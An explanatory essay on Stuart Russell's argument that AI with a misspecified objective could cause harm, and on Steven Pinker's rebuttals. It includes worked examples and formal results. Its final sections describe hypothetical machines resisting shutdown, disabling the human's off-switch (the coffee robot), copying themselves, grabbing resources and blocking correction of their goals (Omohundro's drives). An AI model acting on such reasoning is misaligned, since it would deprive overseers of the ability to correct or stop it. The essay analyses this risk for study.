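# Stuart Russell's misspecified-objective argument for AI risk and Steven Pinker's response

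## What did Pinker and other skeptics think fears of AI got wrong?

The misspecified-objective argument is one of the main arguments for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. It holds that a very capable machine can do great harm without malice if people state its goal wrongly and it then achieves the goal as stated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has made the argument since at least 2014. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for popular books on language, human nature and the decline of violence, is among its most prominent skeptics. They debated it at length in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

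A few terms recur throughout the debate. An *objective* is the quantity, or the ranking of outcomes, that people build or train a machine to pursue. For example, a control engineer might design a controller to minimize the squared distance between a vehicle and its intended path, and a statistician picks a measure of error, called a loss function, to minimize. An *optimizer* is a system that looks for the actions that score best on its objective. A *misspecified* objective differs from what people actually want, usually because they left out something they care about. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, such as a wish to dominate, to something that is not human. Skeptics have often suspected that the fear of AI comes from anthropomorphism.

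On the podcast, Pinker divided fears about AI into two scenarios. In the will-to-power scenario, intelligence alone leads a machine to want domination. People who tell this story tend to argue from precedent that because humans wiped out the dodo and European colonists subjugated indigenous peoples, a machine smarter than humans would do the same to them. In the collateral-damage scenario, a machine has no interest in ruling anybody but relentlessly pursues the goal people gave it and hurts them as a side effect. Pinker rejects both scenarios for different reasons, and much confusion comes from mistaking his reply to one for his reply to the other.

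### The alpha-male objection

Pinker's best-known complaint is that fears of AI assume intelligent machines would seek power. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for Edge.org, Pinker (2015) wrote that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He had used nearly the same words on Edge the previous November, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014).

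Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal. On that definition, the goal has to come from somewhere else, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals one has. As he puts it, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks people link intelligence with ambition because they generalize from themselves. Human intelligence came out of natural selection, a competitive process, so people who can reason also want to beat rivals and accumulate resources. Pinker traces the behavior of despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, which nobody has to build into a machine.

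Pinker sharpened the point in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an excerpt published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he compares the fear that machines will conquer us to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Human reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominance, he writes, but to varying degrees in different people, which suggests that the two are only loosely connected even in humans. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, altruistic blob-like creatures that barbecue themselves to feed hungry humans.

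This is a good argument against the will-to-power scenario, and people on the other side said so early. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, welcomed Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals. It also agreed that expecting megalomaniac machines would be anthropomorphism, but objected that MIRI had never expected them.

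The objection removes a reason to expect hostility from AI, but gives no reason to expect goodwill. Pinker remarked in 2015 that techno-prophets rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. The joke has a point, but there is no more reason to expect a machine that never evolved to turn out female than male. Evolution gave people sympathy and attachment to their children as well as rivalry, and Pinker himself said on the podcast that evolution or culture can put other people's happiness among a person's goals. A machine without that history lacks both the sympathy and the rivalry, so a benevolent AI is as much a special case as a domineering one.

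The objection, though famous as a quip, also supports Pinker's argument about safeguards in his 2015 essay. Pinker first argues that engineers will build safeguards into AI as they did into table saws and space heaters, and that progress is slow enough for people to correct mistakes at every stage. He then asks whether an intelligent system might deliberately disable those safeguards. He answers that only someone who projects alpha-male psychology onto machines would suppose that they want to. Russell thinks a machine could have a reason to disable them without any lust for power, because staying in operation helps it finish its assigned task. If Russell is right, Pinker's reassurance about safeguards needs some other support.

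Other skeptics adopted Pinker's objection. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave four reasons for doubt in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, and for one of them he simply quoted Pinker. The column opens with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI designed to make paperclips runs out of raw materials and starts using any atoms within reach, including those in people. However apt Pinker's passage is against the Terminator, it doesn't address Bostrom's example, because an AI could do this without any alpha-male psychology.

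Shermer also claims that a computer that "wants" to do something must have emotions. This conflicts with Pinker's view, since Pinker had written in 2015 that motivation is a kind of feedback and control, which even a thermostat has in a small way. Shermer's other two reasons, that the disaster requires a long chain of ifs and that slow progress leaves time for checks, do not depend on motives. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, responded to Shermer's related article in *Skeptic* and complained that it had little or nothing to do with the problems that AI safety researchers study.

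The objection has also had support within AI research. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate.

Pinker also doubted how powerful AI could become. He denied that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could climb past humans without limit. He called it "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of some domain, and argued that a machine has to acquire such knowledge by engaging with the world at the world's pace, not just by running an algorithm faster. He described the systems of the 2010s as idiot savants, brittle even at the tasks they had mastered, and thought that an AI bent on conquest would remain "an impotent brain in a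 vat" unless humans cooperated with it. Some of this describes the technology of 2018, and better technology could prove it wrong without affecting his argument about motives. Someone could also accept that argument in full and still fear a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal.

### King Midas, before 2020

Pinker had already described that fear in one sentence of his 2015 essay, as the worry that a system might pursue one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, so effectively that it sacrificed others, such as human safety. He dismissed it because the danger would arise only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, and he thought progress was far too slow for that.

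In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker describes the collateral-damage scenario in detail. He names two precursors in folklore, the tale of a genie who grants three wishes, the last of which is needed to undo the first two, and the tale of King Midas, whose touch turned his food and family to gold. He also uses the modern term "Value Alignment Problem" for the difficulty of getting a machine's goals to match human interests. In his examples, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to maximize happiness puts everyone on dopamine drips or, if it learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces, tiles the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces.

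Pinker called these scenarios "self-refuting." He argued that people gifted enough to build such a machine would not give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand so badly what its builders meant. He even cited Russell's own remark about building bridges in support.

Pinker returned to the subject a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The collection was prompted by the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In the original science-fiction dystopia, Pinker writes, computers enslave people in a quest for domination; in the "newer version" they "subjugate us by accident", by seeking some goal regardless of its side effects. He calls both threats chimerical.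 He repeats much of the dam and paperclip passage almost word for word and reaches the same verdict. He adds an appeal to institutions, arguing that advanced societies have a culture of safety and accusing the prophets of oblivious AI of writing as if it did not exist.

Pinker gets the history wrong. In 2018 he presented the King Midas story as a replacement, one that doomsayers spotted once evil robots had begun to look too kitschy. Yet his own 2019 chapter quotes Wiener's warning that a machine like the djinnee would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided, and Wiener's book first appeared in 1950. Bostrom had described the paperclip machine by 2003. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) invoked the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and summarized the danger as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He wrote it for the same Edge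 discussion in which Pinker made his alpha-male remark. The people Pinker was answering already held the King Midas view, and had not adopted it after losing an argument about evil robots.

Russell's account of the danger therefore fully answers the alpha-male objection, because it requires only a machine that pursues the goal its makers gave it. But Pinker had described, named and rejected this scenario in print well before he spoke with Russell in 2020, so the important question is whether his reasons for rejecting it are good.

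Pinker discussed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's capability does not determine its goals, by name on the podcast, but readers who worry about AI have sometimes missed this. In a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a later exchange between Pinker and a well-known computer scientist, one commenter thought Pinker might never have read about the thesis. Pinker invited the mistake by continuing to lead with a point that at least some of his opponents had granted in 2014. In the exchange with Aaronson, he again mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology", among other sciences.

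### One premise from Hume, two conclusions

Russell and Pinker both accept the view of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason alone cannot settle what to want. Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it led a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. As an extreme example, he said that reason does not forbid someone to let the whole world be destroyed rather than put up with a scratched finger.

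Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. It says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The paper *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* explicitly draws the parallel with Hume but treats Bostrom's thesis as narrower, since it concerns final goals and avoids words like "ethics", which might imply human traits. Pinker sees less of a difference, and on the podcast he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume's distinction.

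Russell traced the same idea to Aristotle, who said that people deliberate about means, not ends. Aristotle's example was a doctor, who does not choose whether to heal. Russell also found the idea in the modern theory of rational choice, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required only that an agent's preferences be consistent and did not ask how the agent acquired them. He added that control theory and statistics take their objectives as given.

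From this shared premise, Pinker concludes that a brilliant machine need not have power as a goal, and Russell concludes that its goals also need not match people's, so somebody has to give it the right ones. Russell wrote in 2014, in a passage AI Impacts quotes in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, that the function a machine maximizes may not match the values of the human race, which are "very difficult to pin down". He wrote there that his primary concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions.

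Both inferences are sound, and they are compatible because a machine might have neither a wish to rule nor any concern for human life. Hume's remark about the finger reads like an early version of Russell's worry, since a man who would rather see the world destroyed than his finger scratched has made no error of reasoning.

Pinker does think reason can lead back to morality. He said on the podcast that anyone who must persuade others cannot get away with claiming that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you", and so conversation pushes people toward something like the Golden Rule. But he also said that this happens only once our interests depend on how others treat us. A machine that could get its way without anyone's agreement would not be under this pressure, and Russell is worried about that kind of machine.

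Neither Pinker nor Russell can derive a forecast from Hume. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will build. To reach his reassuring conclusion, Pinker must also assume that designers will give machines a sensible balance of goals, as they do with cars, and will test the result. Russell must assume that designers will leave out something that matters, however many goals they write down, and that a powerful optimizer will exploit the gap.

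## How can a machine do harm by pursuing the goal it was given?

Russell's argument starts from a gap between the objective people write down and the things they care about. Exams, sales targets and contracts all have such a gap, and people mostly put up with it. Russell thinks they won't be able to put up with it once the thing working toward the objective is good enough at its job. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

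1. A machine chooses the actions that score best on the objective people gave it.
2. People cannot state everything they care about, so the objective leaves something out.
3. A strong optimizer pushes what the objective leaves out to extreme values whenever that raises the score.
4. Therefore, as long as the flawed objective stays in place, a more capable machine does more harm.

This is the King Midas problem. Midas mentioned only gold, and the power that granted his wish had no instructions about dinner.

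The premise about machines applies to any system that has an objective and searches for ways to achieve it, whether or not the system feels anything or bears anyone ill will. Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that the dangerous objectives will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted."

People can state everything they care about in a game, but not in the world outside games. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero on every move until the end and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on the doubling cube and the kind of win. That reward covers everything a player is trying to achieve. Nobody has written a comparable objective for running a hospital, and Russell sees very little chance that anyone could.

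Russell's argument depends mostly on a claim about extreme values. In 2014 he wrote that if a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A machine can do this out of indifference, without hostility, to whatever those variables stand for, provided that it can affect them and that changing them helps its score. Because those conditions don't always hold, Russell could write "often" but not "always".

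The conclusion also holds only if nobody corrects the objective or stops the machine in time. Pinker thinks people will do both as part of ordinary engineering. In his 2022 essay, Russell claims that a highly competent machine, combined with people who specify their preferences imperfectly, is all it takes "to assure catastrophe". His premises don't support a claim that strong, because the size of the harm depends on what people left out of the objective and how much of the world the machine can affect.

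### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. People define the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This description fits very different programs. A route planner starts with a number for each stretch of road, such as its travel time, and finds the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a number called a reward after each step and learns whatever behavior produces the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

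Like control theory and statistics, operations research and economics set an objective and optimize for it. Operations researchers, who plan schedules and supply chains, maximize a reward, and economists maximize one person's utility or the welfare of a group. Russell attributes the resemblance to a shared origin. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should act to get the highest value on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as maximizing expected utility. The founders of AI adopted this idea as their definition of intelligence.

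These disciplines kept improving the theory of how to pursue ends, but they took the ends themselves as given. That is harmless or nearly so in economics, because the people economists study already have preferences. A machine has none until an engineer supplies them, and Russell complains that none of these disciplines offers the engineer much help in finding out what people really want. He told Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he bore some responsibility for the standard model, because the first three editions of his own textbook had taught it.

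### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Russell doesn't claim to have discovered the danger. Wiener (1960) warned about it in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that machines must therefore stay under human control. As a counterexample, he cited a checkers program at IBM that learned from its own games and could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

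Wiener then turned to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from the factory where his son works, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, though it ends in bankruptcy rather than the loss of everything.

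His military example is even closer to Russell's argument because it contains all the premises: a score, something the score omits, and a machine that is good at scoring. A learning machine that controls nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because humanity would probably be wiped out before the machine could learn enough from real nuclear war. Wiener wrote that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing every interest the country has, including its survival.

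In the article's famous sentence, Wiener advises people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He limits this advice to cases where people cannot interfere with the machine once they have started it, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to learn what is going wrong. When Russell quotes the sentence, he keeps the part about interference but cuts the explanation about speed. The explanation matters because a slow machine with a bad objective is only a nuisance, since somebody can switch it off.

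Wiener also mixed this worry with an older one. He compared intelligent machines to slaves, whom masters want to be both clever and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought that improvements in machines would bring nearer the takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. This older worry is much closer to Pinker's will-to-power scenario than to anything in Russell.

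Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main part of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. It has no will, and except when it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer, who either specified them in advance or wrote the rules from which they follow. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press had been presenting Wiener as a new, better-educated Butler, and Samuel's reply is a good one to Butler. Pinker would make much the same reply half a century later.

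Samuel's argument doesn't rule out the harm in the bottle factory example. Suppose he is right that the machine has no intentions except those its programmer specified. A machine told to make as many bottles as possible will still do so, and the owner will go bankrupt. The genies in Wiener's stories also do harm by carrying out the wish. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" could even cover aims nobody had thought of, such as staying switched on, which a machine adopts because they follow from the aim it has. Samuel doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Commenting on an early paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with later work such as the 1960 article.

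Russell took the title of his 2014 Edge comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the opening, which LessWrong reprinted, Russell admits that the story proves nothing about AI, but he uses it against experts who are sure that something is impossible. Wiener had already used stories to show that a badly chosen purpose could turn out terribly. Russell's sentence about n variables and k of them added a general reason to expect this, in terms that anyone who works on optimization can check.

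### Leaving one thing out

A small example shows the mechanism at work. Suppose people value three things, a, b and c, and their well-being is

U = ln a + ln b + ln c.

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of something matters less than the one before. No amount of a or b can make up for running out of c, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero. For example, c could stand for clean air. There are 30 units of resources to divide, so a + b + c = 30. The engineer tells the machine only about a and b, so the machine maximizes ln a + ln b. It starts from a = 5, b = 5 and c = 20.

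| a and b, each | c | Machine's score | People's well-being (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.995 | 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 |
| 14.99995 | 0.0001 | 5.42 | −3.79 |

At first, the machine raises people's well-being. They had more c than they needed, and they benefit as the machine moves some of it into a and b, until all three equal 10. An observer who checked the results at that point would find that the score and well-being had risen together. But the machine keeps going, because every further unit it takes from c still raises the score. When c falls to about 2.7, well-being is back at its starting level, and below that people would have been better off without the machine.

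The last rows of the table show how little the machine gains by doing the most harm. Its score can never go above 5.42. Between c = 1 and c = 0.01, the score rises by about 0.07 while well-being (U) falls by more than 4.5. As c falls further, the score rises by amounts too small to show in the table, and well-being keeps falling without limit. A person would consider this a terrible trade, but the machine's objective doesn't include what is lost.

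The example also shows how a more capable machine can do more harm. A mediocre optimizer that could get no further than (10, 10, 10) would be the best machine these people could own. A stronger one would ruin them by pursuing the same objective, which omits c.

How badly off people end up depends on the logarithms, though. With square roots instead, so that U = √a + √b + √c, well-being starts at 8.94, peaks at 9.49 and ends at 7.75 with c entirely gone. People lose some well-being, but far from all of it. If they had started with 1 unit each of a and b and 28 of c, their well-being would have risen from 7.29 to the same 7.75, so the machine would have left them better off despite its wrong objective. The outcome is disastrous only if people can't do without what the objective leaves out.

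### How general is the pattern?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) point out that AI research usually assumes, without saying so, that better optimization is better for the user. This is surely right if the objective is complete. They both worked at the Berkeley center that Russell founded, and they tried to find out when leaving something out of the objective is bound to do harm.

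In their model, a list of attributes describes the world, and people always prefer more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer has to leave at least one attribute out of the robot's objective, called the *proxy*. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible. The designer knows nothing else about how the robot behaves.

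They first prove that if this process settles down, every attribute the designer left out ends up at its floor. Suppose one of those attributes were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. That would increase the score, so the process could not have settled. They note that this result isn't surprising, and that the resulting state may not even be bad.

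Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must end badly. For every level of well-being, the set of possible states of the world that give people at least that much must be *compact*, which here means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while people stay at or above that level. If this condition holds, then however low a level of well-being one chooses, fully optimizing a proxy that omits any attribute takes people below it, provided the missing attribute's minimum possible value is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot could maximize in a way that keeps returning people to an acceptable level.

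The three-variable example meets the condition if one counts ln a, ln b and ln c as the attributes. It also shows why the floor matters, because well-being could never fall below 5.35 if something beyond the machine's control kept c from dropping below 1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. The best outcome for the designers is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no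 attribute can go below zero and the proxy is a simple sum, the proxy is highest with about 7.07 of each attribute it includes and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. A service that began with 1 of each attribute in the proxy and 7 of each of the others, for a total of 16, would end up moderately worse than it started.

Russell told Pinker that optimizers set forgotten variables to extreme values "under fairly general algebraic conditions", and the theorem supports him. But its conditions exclude many cases. The theorem gives no reason to worry where law, physics or a barrier keeps the forgotten variable from falling far. It doesn't apply where the machine can improve its score without lowering that variable, or where people would accept enough of one thing in exchange for any loss of another. It describes the end result of optimization, so a machine that stops partway may do only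 good. It also assumes that the proxy never changes, and according to the same paper, people can end up better off if they revise the proxy as they go.

An objective that includes everything its designers want can still be wrong if it also rewards a means as though it were partly an end. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward includes the right goal but also gives a little credit for a stepping stone on the way to it. An agent can stay on the stepping stone and collect an average reward of M/20, where M is the large reward for reaching the goal. If it goes for the goal instead, it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state with almost no reward. Averaged over that time, M comes to less than M/20, so an agent that maximizes its average reward stays on the stepping stone permanently. This result requires a large M and a long wait in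 the ordinary state.

### One goal or many?

Pinker's main objection on the podcast was that nobody designs things with a single goal, as the frightening scenarios assume. Having only one goal, he said, "is not true of even the stupid artifacts that we live with". A car's designers want it to get from A to B fast, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He also said that human bodies are "a pretty crummy source of iron", and that he had first taken the paperclip example for a spoof.

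Russell replied that Pinker had mistaken the purpose of the paperclip example. Bostrom built it to show what a very powerful optimizer does with a wrong goal, and how bad people are at foreseeing the consequences of a goal that sounds innocuous. He doesn't think paperclips are a likely way for humanity to end. Russell's own example, a machine that cures cancer by giving people tumors to experiment on, serves the same purpose. Russell compared such cases to the philosopher G. E. Moore's objection to defining the good as whatever maximizes pleasure. Nobody calls Moore naive for attacking an overly simple definition. Each time someone proposes a simple objective, such as making everyone happy, a counterexample shows what is wrong with it and forces people to think harder about what they meant.

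Russell answered that "multiple goals are just a single goal". Suppose an engineer wants a car to be both fast and quiet. If one design is faster and another is quieter, the engineer has to decide how much extra noise a gain in speed is worth. Settling all such trade-offs turns the list of goals into a single ranking of possible outcomes from best to worst. Russell pointed out that decision theorists had studied objectives with many parts for over fifty years, and that Uber's software already balances several goals when it plans a ride to the airport. A list of a thousand goals has the same weakness as a list of one, because it will leave out "probably another million" that its writers never thought of.

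Russell's example of a missing goal is the color of the sky. Lists of what people value tend to cover what people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. Nobody argues about whether to turn the sky orange with pink stripes, so its color isn't on the lists, though many people would be upset if someone changed it.

Russell is right on the narrow question of whether adding goals makes the machine safe. The machine in the worked example already has two goals, a and b, and a third would save the people in the example only if it happened to be c. Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal. That describes the stories fairly, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machine having only one goal. Russell then invited Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper so that others could look for the flaw.

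Pinker's example of the car supports both sides. American cars had been on the road for more than half a century before catalytic converters became standard in the mid-1970s. Exhaust fumes were the kind of problem Russell has in mind, a harm that designers had not considered while they improved the rest of the car. Then people noticed the fumes and installed a part to deal with them, as Pinker expects engineers to do. The brakes let the driver overrule the car, rather than representing a goal that the car weighs against speed.

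### Does every design amount to a ranking of futures?

Russell's reply holds only if a machine really does rank futures, and a complete ranking requires more than a list of goals. To be complete, the ranking must place one of any two outcomes above the other or count them as equal. It must also be consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Russell defended consistency on the podcast with the standard argument that someone with circular preferences can be led around the circle forever, paying a little at each step. This argument gives less support to completeness, because a person who declines to compare two outcomes hasn't yet agreed to any losing trade.

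Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people find unacceptable. One of them is that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A complete and acceptable list of values may therefore not exist, in which case even a careful engineer could not write one down.

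Eckersley's remedy is to let the machine treat some outcomes as incomparable, as a person torn between two options does. This does not protect anything left out of the machine's ranking, as the three-variable example shows. Suppose the machine refuses to trade a against b, and counts a change as an improvement only if it lowers neither and raises at least one. It would approve going from (5, 5, 20) to (14.995, 14.995, 0.01) because both a and b rise, and c still falls to 0.01. If the engineer includes c under the same rule, no change that lowers c counts as an improvement, and the machine has no reason to leave the starting point. People keep their clean air but lose the chance of reaching (10, 10, 10). Eckersley recognizes this difficulty. He says a machine facing incomparable options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for something clearly better, but concedes that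 none of these is ideal.

Hard limits do better in the example, where a rule that c must never fall below 10 brings the machine to exactly the best outcome. But whoever writes the rule has to know about c, and could therefore have put it in the objective. Russell's claim about rankings also still applies, because a machine with a hard limit in effect ranks every future that breaks the limit below every future that keeps it. He granted that adding prohibitions reduces the risk, but denied that it changes the structure of the problem. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he compares adding prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. Almost any action also has some tiny probability of breaking a given limit, so an absolute limit would forbid nearly everything, and a workable one requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable.

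Asking the machine for less is more promising. If the engineer tells it that 10 units each of a and b are enough, it can stop at (10, 10, 10), which leaves 10 units of c even though nobody mentioned c. A target like this can protect things the engineer forgot, which neither an incomplete ranking nor a hard limit could do.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains why limiting the goal may not work. Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, uses the version of the sorcerer's apprentice in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The goal looks modest, since adding water to a full cauldron doesn't raise the score. But a machine that maximizes its *expected* score will also act to raise the probability of success. If the broom assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the cauldron being full and has resources to spare, it can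 always use them to raise that probability a little, such as by fetching more water in case the cauldron has a leak. In the same way, a machine whose goal required only 10 units of a and b could still drain c to build up a reserve in case some of its a went missing.

This objection applies to machines that maximize the chance of reaching a target, and engineers don't have to build them that way. They could have the machine accept the first plan it finds with, say, a 99 percent chance of success. Such a machine wouldn't favor the plan that drains c, but it would accept that plan if it found it first. Soares describes what people want from the broom as "not try too hard", but as of 2017 nobody had turned that into a specification he trusted.

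The harm a machine can do depends on what it can affect as well as on its objective. Uber's software ranks routes to the airport, and its ranking leaves out nearly everything people care about, including the color of the sky. This does no harm because the software can't change the sky. Pinker described this kind of safety on the podcast when he spoke of "building tools that solve specific problems". Limiting what a system can do is a real answer to the argument, and it doesn't require a complete list of human values. But people give up some of this safety each time they let a system do more. Russell estimates that general-purpose AI that brought everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion today, and he attributes its value to its generality, the ability to do whatever needs doing.

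## Why would a machine with no will to live resist being switched off?

If people can correct a wrong objective in time, as Pinker expects them to, it is only a nuisance. Russell therefore also has to show that a capable machine with the wrong objective would obstruct the people trying to correct it. He has to do so without assuming the machine has a survival instinct, or Pinker's complaint about alpha-male psychology would apply to his argument.

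Russell's answer is that the machine would have *instrumental subgoals*, things a system pursues only because they help with another goal. A driver going to the airport, for example, wants fuel only to get there. Russell's own example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. "It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead," he told Vanity Fair, in an interview quoted in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Staying switched on is part of the robot's plan, just like walking to the counter, and doesn't require a fear of death.

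### The arithmetic of the coffee robot

In 2019, Russell described a toy example using a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each one and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off before it succeeds, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button.

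Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1 and the human switches the agent off with probability p. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, so pressing is better by p. Even if p is only 1 percent, the agent presses the button because 1 is more than 0.99.

The words "however small" hold only if pressing the button doesn't lower the agent's expected reward. If pressing lowers it by c, because it takes time or might go wrong, the agent presses only when p is larger than c. With p at 0.01 and c at 0.05, it does better to leave the human alone and accept the risk. An engineer can also raise c by subtracting points for harming people. Much of the later argument between Russell and his critics amounts to a dispute about how large c would be in real life, and whether engineers could make it large enough for every method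 of interference a clever machine might find.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the general argument a decade earlier. His conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a harmless-sounding chess-playing robot. He argues that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The word is unfortunate because it suggests an urge, when he is only predicting which plans will score well.

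The reasoning is the same for each drive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrates it with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. More resources, more copies of itself and better algorithms would also mean more or better chess.

The drive to preserve the goal itself matters most to whether engineers can correct mistakes. If they change a robot's goal from chess to checkers, it will play less chess. A robot that ranks futures by how much good chess they contain ranks that future low, so it has a reason to prevent the change even if nobody plans to switch it off. A robot given the wrong objective could therefore resist having it corrected.

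Omohundro allowed for exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he described three cases in which a system would gain by changing its own goals. In one, a system comes to value retaliation even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and lets others know this to deter attacks. He also accepted that a machine whose goal was to turn itself off would not protect itself, though he thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right about rationality, it may not help with a machine built to maximize a fixed score, because such a machine judges a proposed change to its goals by the score it is trying to maximize when it chooses.

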